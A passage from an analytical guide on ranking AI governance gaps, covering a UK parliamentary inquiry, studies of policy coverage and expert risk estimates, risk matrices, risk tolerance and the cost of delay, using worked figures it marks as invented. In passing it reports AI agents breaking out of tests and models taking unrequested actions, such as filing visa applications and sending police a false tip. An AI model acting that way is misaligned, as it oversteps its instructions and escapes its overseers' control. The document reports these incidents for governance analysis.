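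A list like this also reflects who gave evidence. According to the committee's announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the inquiry first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then from representatives of four AI companies, and then from the AI Security Institute and officials. None of the ten gaps concerns jobs. Two months earlier, another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had looked at AI with a different objective. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), covers sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and facial recognition in public places. The report's main criticisms are that no single body coordinates AI regulation and that large developers can pass liability on to the weaker organisations that use their systems. The two reports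 overlap most clearly on liability and redress.

### Comparing documents with risks

The second method starts from harms. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) applied it to 684 US federal laws, bills, executive orders and agency papers whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The team, which included researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), examined how these documents treat 24 risks, from fraud to environmental harm, and 14 sectors of the economy.

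They measured breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of all the documents that mention a risk or sector. Depth is the share of those documents that clearly describe actual measures, rather than giving the topic only a sentence or two. Health care, for instance, appears in 170 of the 684 documents (a breadth of 25%), and 67 of those 170 describe measures in detail (a depth of 39%).

| Sector or risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Depth |
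| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National security | 415 | 61% | 68% |
| Public administration | 392 | 57% | 69% |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 | 25% | 39% |
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 14% | 39% |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 22% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 43% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 19% |
| Interactions between many AI agents | 9 | 1% | 11% |

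Government writes more about itself, and in more detail, than about anything else. Almost half the documents mention security weaknesses in AI systems, but fewer than a quarter of those describe what anyone should do about them.

Low breadth alone doesn't reveal a gap, because some sectors have less to fear from AI. Hung and colleagues therefore compared coverage with how vulnerable each sector is to each risk, using ratings from 1 to 5 that 272 experts gave in a Delphi study, an anonymous survey in several rounds. For one risk and one sector, the attention score is

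divergence = (*v* − 1)/4 − *s*

where *v* is the vulnerability rating and *s* is the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. A rating of 4 becomes 0.75. If 30% of the documents on the risk mention the sector, the divergence is 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45. Finance and fraud make a more extreme pair. A rating of 5 becomes 1, and only 20% of the documents on fraud and scams mention finance, so the divergence is 0.80.

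The team combined each sector's 24 divergences into one score by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. This gives extra weight to neglect that is concentrated in a few risks. With two risks, for example, divergences of 0.45 and 0.45 combine to 0.45, while 0.10 and 0.80, which have the same average, combine to 0.57. Squaring also removes minus signs, so attention beyond what the rating suggests raises the score just as neglect does. That probably matters little here because most divergences are positive, but anyone copying the method should check whether theirs are too.

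A second score also accounts for depth. It replaces *s* with √(*s* × *d*′), where *d* is the depth for that pair and *d*′ = 0.1 + 0.9*d*. In the example above, a depth of 40% would give a divergence of 0.38, and a depth of 10% would give 0.51.

Finance has the largest divergence of any sector on the first score, and finance and health care have the largest on the second. The experts' median rating for finance was 5, "extremely vulnerable", on 17 of the 24 risks, but fewer than 30% of the documents on each broad category of risk mention finance.

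Hung and colleagues offer the scores only as a relative ranking of sectors. A divergence of 0.45 does not measure the size of a gap, because a vulnerability rating and a share of documents are different kinds of quantity. A divergence of zero would require 75% of all documents on a risk to mention one particular sector.

A bigger problem with the finding about finance and health care is that AGORA, the archive that supplied the documents, covers texts that deal directly with AI and typically leaves out general laws. Banks and hospitals are among the most heavily regulated organisations, and a rule that a bank must be able to justify its lending decisions applies whether or not it uses AI. The low coverage might mean only that legislators saw no need to repeat existing rules. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that general rules may not fully address the problems AI brings, such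 as decisions nobody can explain. Their data can't show whether the general rules are enough.

The count also includes bills that never became law, and gives a narrow bill the same weight as a major executive order. It excludes state laws. The study describes no filter for whether a text is still in force, and AGORA's entry for President Biden's main order on AI, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, marks it as "now defunct". A language model coded the texts, after a trial that compared several models with human reviewers on six documents.

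Even perfect coding would measure how much attention a topic gets, not how well people are protected. One sentence that lets a regulator fine a company may protect people better than a fifty-page strategy. A study like this is therefore best used to decide where to look. A health ministry that sees low coverage of its sector might go through the UK committee's ten items for hospitals and check whether anyone already has each power over a faulty diagnostic system.

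### Commitments and enforceable duties

In 2026 an analyst posted an informal comparison online that tries to measure enforcement as well as what governance documents say. It scores 21 governance instruments, including the EU's AI Act, NIST's framework and the safety policies of several AI companies, against 29 risks. An instrument scores 0 if it doesn't mention a risk, 1 if it mentions it, 2 if it sets out provisions and 3 if it backs those provisions with enforcement. The average score was 0.64. When the analyst grouped the risks into eight categories, only 2% of instrument-category pairs reached the top level.

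The companies' voluntary rules scored higher than the law on some of the risks from the most advanced models. On keeping AI systems under control and true to their intended goals, Anthropic's policy averaged 2.3 and the AI Act 1.3. But on economic risks, Anthropic's policy averaged 0.3 and Google DeepMind's scored zero. This is roughly what one would expect, since companies write rules about dangers their own engineers can test for and have little reason to write any about job losses or their own market power.

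The exact scores are not very reliable. The analyst states that no company policy scored 3 on any risk, which is impossible if one of them averaged 2.3. Promises are also scored generously, since a detailed voluntary policy scores only one point below a law with penalties.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence shows how much that one point can hide. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, a company should have four layers of control:

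- controls on what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

On paper, this partly addresses the third and fourth gaps on the UK list, independent checks and internal controls, but the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Amodei called the accord only "a start", while White House adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

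An enforceable duty needs someone who owes it, an outside body that can check whether they have met it, and a consequence if they haven't. The accord meets the first requirement. It only partly meets the second, because the outside auditor reports to the company's own board. It sets no consequence, so a company that dismissed its auditor next year would break its promise but face no penalty under the accord.

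Commitments still have some value. Much of what the public knows about AI agents breaking out of tests comes from companies that disclosed it themselves. An analyst could reasonably record a commitment as partial cover, and note who could withdraw it and whether anyone outside the company would notice.

### A test for a real gap

Analysts can tell real gaps from apparent ones by asking whether other law already applies, whether someone has the power to act, whether that power is funded, and whether anyone has used it.

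The British government's main answer to lists like the committee's rests on the first question. In a written answer from April, reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) page, minister Kanishka Narayan said regulation should, with few exceptions, apply to AI at the point of use. On this view, the medical regulator handles AI in hospitals, the financial regulator handles it in banks, and a separate AI law would mostly duplicate their work. The argument works well for a faulty diagnostic tool but poorly for the Hugging Face incident, which happened during a test, when there was no point of use and so no sector regulator in charge. The government may be less sure of its position now. In a September letter to the committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was still examining how existing institutions and rules need to respond, and had ruled nothing out.

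A law can seem to cover a gap that falls outside its scope. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill contains a duty to report incidents, which might appear to close the sixth gap. In February an opposition spokesman, Ben Spencer, moved an amendment to add new kinds of failure involving machine-learning systems, including failures caught in time (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). Five months later parliamentarians were still complaining that the bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it" (Howse, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*, 2026).

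On the second question, people can easily mistake knowing about a risk for having the power to stop it. In a Commons exchange reproduced in Westminster Brief, a minister listed the AI Security Institute among the government's achievements, along with new powers to bring unregulated chatbots under the rules on illegal content. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds replied that the institute's testing had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. An institute that can only test and advise could not have stopped Grok from doing this, however good its tests were.

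Funding is the hardest thing to judge from legal and policy documents, because a statute reads the same however many inspectors its regulator has. The evidence is in budgets and staff lists. The United Nations panel found that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, which suggests that many powers would fail for lack of capacity even if legislatures granted them.

The last question needs care because an unused power may be working as a deterrent. It is more informative to look for an occasion when someone should have used the power, such as the Hugging Face incident. California had a law on reporting AI incidents, but officials there said this one fell below its threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent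 investigation or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

The first question answered "no" indicates the remedy. If no law applies and nobody has the power to act, the remedy is probably legislation. If the power exists but there is no staff to use it, the remedy is funding. If the power has staff but failed in a similar case, the remedy is to rewrite a threshold or find out why officials held back. A list that records the gap only as "incident reporting" doesn't show these differences.

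### Three gaps for the worked examples

From here on, the examples take Britain as the country deciding and use three gaps: mandatory incident reporting, a statutory power to halt deployment, and an international agreement on the most capable models.

The test narrows the reporting gap from the earlier examples. At least one law now requires organisations to report serious AI incidents, but Britain does not require developers to report failures during training, testing and internal use, including near misses (events that could easily have become incidents). GovAI recommends adding both these failures and near misses to the existing regimes.

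The United States has moved in this direction without passing a law. In October, a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices that cover near misses (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The agencies define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. This definition seems to cover the case of an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice form but instead filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website.

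Another of Hoefer's cases shows that a reporting duty alone may not be enough. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October. A deadline that ran from discovery would have shortened only the last part of that delay, so the duty would also have to require companies to monitor what their models do.

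The lack of a power to halt deployment replaces the earlier testing gap, because a public test helps only if somebody can act on a bad result. The harm is still an AI-assisted attack on a power supply, so the dates already estimated for it apply. The gap is real in Britain, where the new chatbot powers concern illegal content and the committee found no power to restrict or halt a model that is dangerous in other ways. The EU does not have this gap, because the AI Act allows the European Commission to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model.

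An international agreement replaces the support gap. Most rich countries already have unemployment insurance that pays out whatever caused the job loss, so the first question reduces the support gap to whether an existing scheme is large enough. The size of that scheme could still matter more than anything else over thirty years, but it is largely a question for a finance ministry.

The agreement is not among the committee's ten gaps, which are all domestic. However, the MPs name a convention on AI safety as one of five approaches that may be necessary, and they are taking evidence on how Britain could help secure one in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature in 2024, but it sets no common limits on the most capable models and does not provide for inspections of them. Firms in the United States and China develop most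 of those models, outside the reach of British law. Britain could order a dangerous model off its own market, but an attacker abroad could still use it against a British power station.

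## Rating the risk behind each gap

Once the list holds only real gaps, the next task is to rate the harm likely to follow if each one stays open. Each rating needs a scenario that describes what happens, as well as a likelihood and a severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recounts that the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick put the scenario first, but analysts often leave it out. Without one, two officials may both rate "AI cyberattacks" as severe when one is thinking of a stolen customer list and the other of a week without electricity.

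A scenario also helps an analyst estimate likelihood, because the analyst can break it into steps that colleagues can dispute one at a time. The chance of an AI-assisted attack on a power supply by 2036, which the worked example put at 18%, could come from three invented estimates: a 90% chance that a capable enough model exists in time, a 50% chance that some group then tries, and a 40% chance that the attempt succeeds (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this kind of modelling as still in its early stages for the most capable AI, compared with other safety-critical industries.

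### From one score to a range of outcomes

The simplest method is to score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. An attack with a likelihood of 3 and a severity of 5 scores 15. Some organisations add more factors. One AI company multiplies likelihood, severity and "observability" to give each hazard a score between 1 and 64. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company no marks for defining its method, because the company does not explain how it arrives at the component scores.

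Multiplying severity by likelihood requires a single severity rating, even for an event that could turn out mild or terrible. Giving a probability to each level of severity avoids this problem. *Severity × Likelihood*, a web page by the MIT research group FutureTech, works through an example.

| Level of harm | Probability | Level × probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 Negligible | 20% | 0.20 |
| 2 Minor | 30% | 0.60 |
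| 3 Substantial | 30% | 0.90 |
| 4 Severe | 15% | 0.60 |
| 5 Catastrophic | 5% | 0.25 |

The last column adds up to an expected severity of 2.55, and the bottom three rows give a 50% chance of substantial harm or worse.

Two risks can match on both of these numbers and still differ greatly. For example, an invented second risk might have a 50% chance of minor harm, a 45% chance of substantial harm and a 5% chance of severe harm. Its expected severity is also 2.55, and its chance of substantial harm or worse is also 50%, but it has no chance of causing a catastrophe.

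How much this matters depends on the size of the steps between levels. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale on which a minor financial loss runs from $10,000 to $1 million, a substantial one up to $100 million, a severe one up to $10 billion, and a catastrophic one from $100 billion to $10 trillion or more. If typical losses at these four levels are $100,000, $10 million, $1 billion and $1 trillion, the first risk has an expected loss of about $50 billion and the second about $55 million. Averaging the level numbers rates the two risks as equal because it treats the step from 4 to 5 as the same size as the step from 1 to 2.

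Severity scales often lack a stated reason for their levels. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) examined 210 tests of AI safety. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. A rating should therefore keep the probability of each severity level, or at least report the probability of the worst level next to the average.

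### What 272 experts expected by 2030

Saeri and colleagues ran the Delphi study that supplied the vulnerability ratings for the comparison with US documents. Few earlier surveys had compared AI risks with one another. The study covered 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to AI that pursues its own goals, and included 272 experts from 37 countries. In September 2025, each expert spread 100 percentage points across the five severity levels for every risk within their expertise. In October and again in November, they saw the group's ratings and one another's anonymous reasons, and could revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

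The period was five years, which the team considered short enough for experts to draw on visible trends and long enough for AI to change substantially. Experts rated each risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest expected severity under business as usual.

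| Risk | Expected severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics (developers or states racing each other) | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) |

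A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or similarly large damage to something like democracy or privacy. The panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

Under pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%. Three were at 12% (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm) and two were at 11% (inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation). None of the 24 risks fell below 5%. Competitive dynamics dropped to 7%, one of the largest falls.

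The fall in estimated risk between the two scenarios is more useful for ranking governance gaps than the starting level, because closing a gap removes only the part of a risk that depends on it. However, the team deliberately described the second scenario very briefly, so different experts may have imagined different policies. Nobody can therefore attribute the ten-point fall in competitive dynamics to any particular policy, such as a treaty or a licensing law.

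The experts also rated how vulnerable each group was to each risk and how responsible it was for addressing it, again from 1 to 5. Users and members of the public affected by AI had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, but the affected public's median responsibility rating was only 2 or 3 for most risks. Developers of general-purpose models had median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies had the same ratings for most.

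Saeri and colleagues compare this with aviation, where passengers face the danger while manufacturers and regulators have to prevent it. But mandatory standards and liability give aircraft manufacturers a strong reason to do so. An AI developer that slows down to work on safety bears the cost itself, while others get most of the benefit. A government should therefore be cautious about letting developers decide which gaps are urgent.

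### How far to trust the expert ratings

A government can learn almost nothing from the order of the top five, because their severity scores differ by at most 0.05 on a five-point scale and a 17.5% chance of catastrophe lies inside all five intervals. The intervals reflect only how much the average might move with a different sample of experts, so the true value could lie well outside them.

A "catastrophe" on this scale can also be milder than the word suggests. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output, and a wave of AI-assisted fraud could cause one without killing anybody. The team first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it after pilot testing because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. The same top level includes irreversible global authoritarian rule, which Saeri and colleagues acknowledge may be closer in severity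 to 100 million deaths than to one million.

The percentages are experts' beliefs, not observed frequencies, as the team points out. The team chose people for their knowledge of AI risk, not for their forecasting record. Experts who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues, and each rated only their own fields, where they may be most worried. Some fields also had few experts, with only 34 of the 272 claiming expertise in environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10%.

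In a separate question, all the experts, whatever their field, could name up to three risks that most concerned them over the five years. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Competitive dynamics and false information, both in the top five by severity, were not among the five most common choices. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth here but twentieth by severity. Experts may worry more about well-publicised risks outside their field, or they may care about harms that the severity scale captures poorly.

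MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against adding the risks up, because the categories overlap. One AI-assisted attack could count as a cyberattack, a dangerous capability and a security weakness. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, but if the categories overlapped completely, it would be only as high as the largest single figure, 21.5%. "Governance failure" is also one of the 24 risks, so including it when rating governance gaps would count a missing rule twice, as the cause of a harm and as a harm itself.

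Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but their definition of catastrophe required about 800 million deaths. That stricter definition could explain most of the difference. If the chance of a disaster is inversely proportional to its death toll, a 20% chance of a million deaths implies a 0.025% chance of 800 million. If it is inversely proportional to the square root of the toll, the figure is 0.7%. These calculations are only illustrative, because many of the catastrophes the experts had in mind might involve financial losses rather than deaths.

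Neither group's estimates can be fully trusted, because the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated AI progress and the Delphi experts have no forecasting record to check. The study gives good reason to put cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities and concentrated power near the top of a list, but much weaker reason to use the 21.5% figure in a calculation.

### How the period changes the order

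Saeri and colleagues used a single period, so their study can't show how the order would change over a longer one. A survey behind the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) allows that comparison because it asked people to rate the severity of 33 global risks over both two and ten years.

| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 30 | 5 |
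| Geoeconomic confrontation | 1 | 19 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| Extreme weather | 4 | 1 |
| Loss of biodiversity | 26 | 2 |
| Economic downturn | 11 | 24 |

AI rises further than any other risk. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents see AI's dangers as distant, or as part of more immediate risks such as war and misinformation. If the second explanation is right, AI ranks low over two years partly because of how the survey divides up the risks. An AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, could count under "cyber insecurity", which ranked sixth over two years.

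The wording of the question also matters. The 2026 ranking counts how many people named each risk as the top one, while the 2028 and 2036 rankings use severity scores. AI's eighth place for 2026 therefore can't be compared directly with its later places to conclude that the danger is high now, disappears by 2028 and returns by 2036.

Britain has changed the periods covered by its national risk assessments several times. Before 2019, one assessment looked at domestic emergencies over five years and another at wider security risks over twenty, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*. The government then merged them. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* notes that the public version later moved from two years to five, but only for non-malicious risks. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) keeps that division, using two years for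 attacks because malicious threats can change much more quickly.

The register scores likelihood in five bands: 1 for below 0.2%, 2 for 0.2% to 1%, 3 for 1% to 5%, 4 for 5% to 25%, and 5 for anything higher. Suppose sabotage and accidents each have a 2% chance per year of causing a national power failure. Sabotage assessed over two years has a 4% chance and scores 3, while an accident assessed over five years has a 9.6% chance and scores 4. The accident looks more likely only because its score covers five years instead of two. With the invented figures in the worked example, an AI-assisted attack on a power supply would score 3 over two years, 4 over ten and 5 over thirty.

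The government classes AI as a chronic risk, like climate change, and assesses it by a separate method, so AI as a whole has no place on this scale. Officials must also show how AI could worsen sudden events on the register, such as cyberattacks. This approach suits a general-purpose technology, whose harms come through many events, but it means a minister cannot look up how AI compares with flooding.

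### What a risk matrix hides

The British register plots its risks on a risk matrix, with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Cox (2008) analysed such matrices mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. It can put very different risks in the same cell and even rate the smaller of two risks higher.

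Multiplying scores from the British likelihood bands and the Delphi study's scale of financial loss can rank a risk with a smaller expected loss above one with a larger expected loss. For example, hypothetical risk A has a 6% chance of causing a $110 million loss. It scores 4 for likelihood and 4 for severity, which multiply to 16. Risk B has a 4% chance of causing a $9 billion loss and scores 3 × 4 = 12. A ranks above B, although A's expected loss is $6.6 million and B's is $360 million.

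Cox found that when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a risk matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. AI governance gaps often follow this pattern. Unreported faults are common and usually do limited harm, while a successful attack on a power supply would be rare and very damaging. Cox also warned that two users may give the same risk opposite ratings, and that the matrix's categories cannot show where money would reduce risk most.

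Readers have trouble with these grids too. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) ran two online experiments with 2,699 participants, using grids modelled on the British register. Each likelihood band in these grids is about five times as high as the one below, but its label is only one higher. People compared risks more accurately when the labels were 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The matrices did not always work better than a short paragraph.

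Risk matrices remain popular because they are simple and colourful. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) observes that people recommend them especially when data are scarce. Data on AI risks usually are. A matrix is acceptable for showing a board roughly where the risks lie, as long as the underlying probabilities and harms are printed beside it and the ranking is calculated from those figures.

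### Britain's ratings before Covid-19

British officials had rated a flu pandemic as the country's most significant civil emergency risk since 2005. A briefing for the incoming health secretary in 2018 put the chance of a pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century, and the deaths in a reasonable worst case at 750,000. Over five years, 3% a year comes to about 14%. The high rating still left the country badly prepared, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found five flaws in how officials had assessed the risk:

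- They relied on a single pandemic scenario, influenza.
- They planned to cope with the illness and deaths, and gave little thought to preventing them.
- They neglected knock-on effects, including those of the government's own response.
- They overlooked long-term weaknesses, such as poor health and poverty, that made some people more vulnerable.
- They did not connect the ratings to the equipment, skills and staff that a response would need.

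The 2019 figures show the first flaw. Officials had one scenario for pandemic flu, with 820,000 deaths, and one for a new infectious disease, with 200. They had based the second on the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003. They had no scenario for a new virus that was not flu but spread as widely. The Inquiry rejected some witnesses' claim that Covid-19 was unforeseeable, because SARS and MERS had already shown how dangerous coronaviruses could be.

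A government could repeat this mistake with AI by rating only an attack on the electricity supply. It might strengthen the network and still lack the powers to deal with an AI agent that escapes from a company's test. Katharine Hammond, who ran the responsible Cabinet Office unit, told the Inquiry that the unit did not have the capacity for several pandemic scenarios. Limited capacity is a serious objection to writing several scenarios for each risk in a register of nearly 100. It is less serious for a ministry with ten gaps, which could write two or three scenarios for each and choose ones that call for different powers.

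Officials also assumed different responses in the two scenarios, which explains part of the difference between 820,000 and 200 deaths. They assumed no countermeasures against the flu, but assumed that basic contact tracing would contain the other outbreak. People rating AI risks should state which safeguards they assume, since a model's danger depends heavily on whether those safeguards work.

The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the national assessment in 2021, advised the government to base its priorities on impact and preparedness rather than likelihood, which is hard to estimate confidently. The Inquiry agreed. Taken literally, this advice would give far-fetched catastrophes as much attention as plausible ones. A workable version would use likelihood to decide whether a scenario belongs on the list, then rank by impact and preparedness. The 2014 and 2016 assessments used a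 threshold like this, leaving out anything with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance over five years. Experts who can't agree whether an AI-assisted attack has a 4% or a 20% chance might easily agree that the chance exceeds 1 in 20,000.

Governments can also fail to act on a good estimate. In early 2020 all four UK governments knew that, in the reasonable worst case, up to 80% of the population would catch the virus. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 report* found that they still failed to act with enough urgency, and called February 2020 "a lost month".

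### Setting a risk tolerance

A risk score has no effect unless a responsible body has decided how much risk is too much and what must happen above that level. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* states that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require action. Britain has no such threshold for AI, which is the first gap the parliamentary committee identified, so no minister has to respond even if a panel of experts puts the chance at 21.5%.

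*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, shows how to set a tolerance for risk. It sets two limits on a person's annual chance of death. The upper limit is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, which is stricter because others impose the risk on them. Above the upper limit, a risk is normally unacceptable whatever its benefits. The lower limit is 1 in a million for both groups, and the regulator seldom asks for further reductions below it. Between the limits, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

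The regulator also treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, roughly a hundred times that limit. This supports MIT's use of "intolerable", but the British limit applies to a single industrial site, not to a technology in use everywhere, and some of the Delphi study's catastrophes would kill nobody.

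For AI, a usable tolerance would specify the harm, the period, the highest acceptable chance and the person who must act if an estimate exceeds it. A government might decide, for instance, that the chance of AI causing a national emergency lasting weeks must stay below 0.5% over ten years, and that if it doesn't, the responsible minister must bring Parliament a remedy within six months. Experts can advise on the 0.5% limit, but choosing it is a political decision.

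The government should set its tolerance before it sees the estimates, or officials will be tempted to pick a figure that existing policy already meets. It should also say which estimate counts, because under deep uncertainty that choice can matter as much as the tolerance. If reasonable estimates run from 0.1% to 3%, for example, a rule that uses the middle one may permit what a rule that uses the highest would forbid.

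### Rating the three gaps

The worked example gave an AI-assisted attack on a power supply an average harm of 10 units. Suppose the 18% chance of an attack by 2036 consists of a 12% chance of a brief outage (2 units of harm), a 5% chance of an outage lasting days (12 units) and a 1% chance of a national outage lasting weeks (96 units). The expected harm is 0.24 + 0.60 + 0.96 = 1.8 units, the same as before, but more than half of it comes from the least likely outcome.

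The missing international agreement needs separate figures. Suppose the chance of serious harm to Britain from a model beyond the reach of British law is 1% by 2028, 10% by 2036 and 30% by 2056, with an average harm of 30 units. These figures, like all the others in the table, are invented.

| Gap | Expected harm by 2028 | By 2036 | By 2056 | Chance of a national emergency by 2036 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
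| Incident reporting | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | Close to zero |
| Power to halt deployment | 0.4 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 1% |
| International agreement | 0.3 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 2.5% |

The power to halt deployment ranks first over two years, and the international agreement ranks first over ten and thirty years. Some attacks could count under both, so the rows should not be added together. Both gaps exceed the 0.5% tolerance, so the government would have to respond to both, whichever ranked first. The reporting gap is within the tolerance, but its rating covers only the harm from repeated faults and leaves out the warning that incident reports could give officials about a model they might need to halt.

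## Adding lead times and closing windows to the ranking

Which gap to work on first depends on the size of the harm and on how much worse the outcome would be if work started later. Suppose one harm is enormous but cannot occur for twenty years, and its remedy takes five years to put in place. Work on the remedy could begin fifteen years from now without any loss. A much smaller harm that could occur in two years, with a remedy that takes one, needs attention now. Nobody knows exactly when AI's effects will occur, but the same reasoning works with probabilities.

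### The cost of starting later

Let *B* be the benefit of a measure if it is ready before the effect arrives, *L* its lead time in years, and *F*(*t*) the chance that the effect arrives within *t* years. A measure started today is ready after *L* years. The chance that the effect has not arrived by then is 1 − *F*(*L*), so the expected benefit is *B* × [1 − *F*(*L*)]. If work starts *d* years later, the expected benefit is *B* × [1 − *F*(*L* + *d*)]. Subtracting one from the other gives

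cost of delay = *B* × [*F*(*L* + *d*) − *F*(*L*)]

The part in brackets is the chance that the effect arrives after the measure would be ready if started promptly, but before it would be ready if started late. If the effect comes sooner, even a prompt start is too late, and if it comes later, the delay does no damage. A measure with a huge benefit may therefore not be urgent if this chance is small.

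The formula assumes that a measure works fully if it is ready in time and not at all otherwise, and that *B* is the same whenever the effect arrives. It also leaves out anything gained by waiting, such as a better-designed rule.

The worked example uses new invented numbers, in units that can't be compared with those in the ratings. For simplicity, all three measures guard against the same effect, which is that AI agents able to carry out serious attacks almost unaided come into wide use.

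| Gap | Benefit if ready in time | Lead time | Effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reporting | 20 | 1 year | 1 |
| Power to halt deployment | 60 | 3 years | 4 |
| International agreement | 100 | 5 years | 10 |

Two officials disagree about when the effect will arrive. One has a broad view and, like Ord, puts the chance of arrival within five years at about one in five. The other has an early view, though a less extreme one than the AI Futures Project's.

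| Chance that the effect arrives within | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 7 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early view | 10% | 28% | 46% | 63% |
| Broad view | 3% | 10% | 20% | 28% |

On the early view, the loss from delaying the power to halt by two years is 60 × (46% − 28%) = 10.8 units. Dividing by the effort of 4 gives 2.7 units per unit of effort, which is the figure to compare when staff are scarce.

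| Gap | Cost of a two-year delay, early view | Per unit of effort | Cost of a two-year delay, broad view | Per unit of effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reporting | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Power to halt deployment | 10.8 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| International agreement | 17.0 | 1.7 | 8.0 | 0.8 |

The agreement has the largest benefit but ranks last per unit of effort on both views. On the early view, the chance of arrival rises by about 18 percentage points in every two-year period, so incident reporting ranks first because it takes the least effort. On the broad view, the chance rises by only 7 points between years one and three but by 10 points between years three and five, when a delayed power to halt would be missing. This puts the power to halt first, but its lead of 1.5 to 1.4 over incident reporting is too small to rely on, since lowering the five-year chance from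 20% to 19% would reverse it.

Ranking by unit of effort can also mislead when measures are large and cannot be split. Suppose the government has 10 units of effort to spend over the next two years. If it follows the ranking, it spends 5 on reporting and the power to halt, and the other 5 are not enough for the agreement. On the early view, delaying the agreement leads to a loss of 17 units. If the government spends all 10 on the agreement instead, the loss from delaying the other two measures is only 14.4. A body with a few big projects should therefore compare whole programmes of work.

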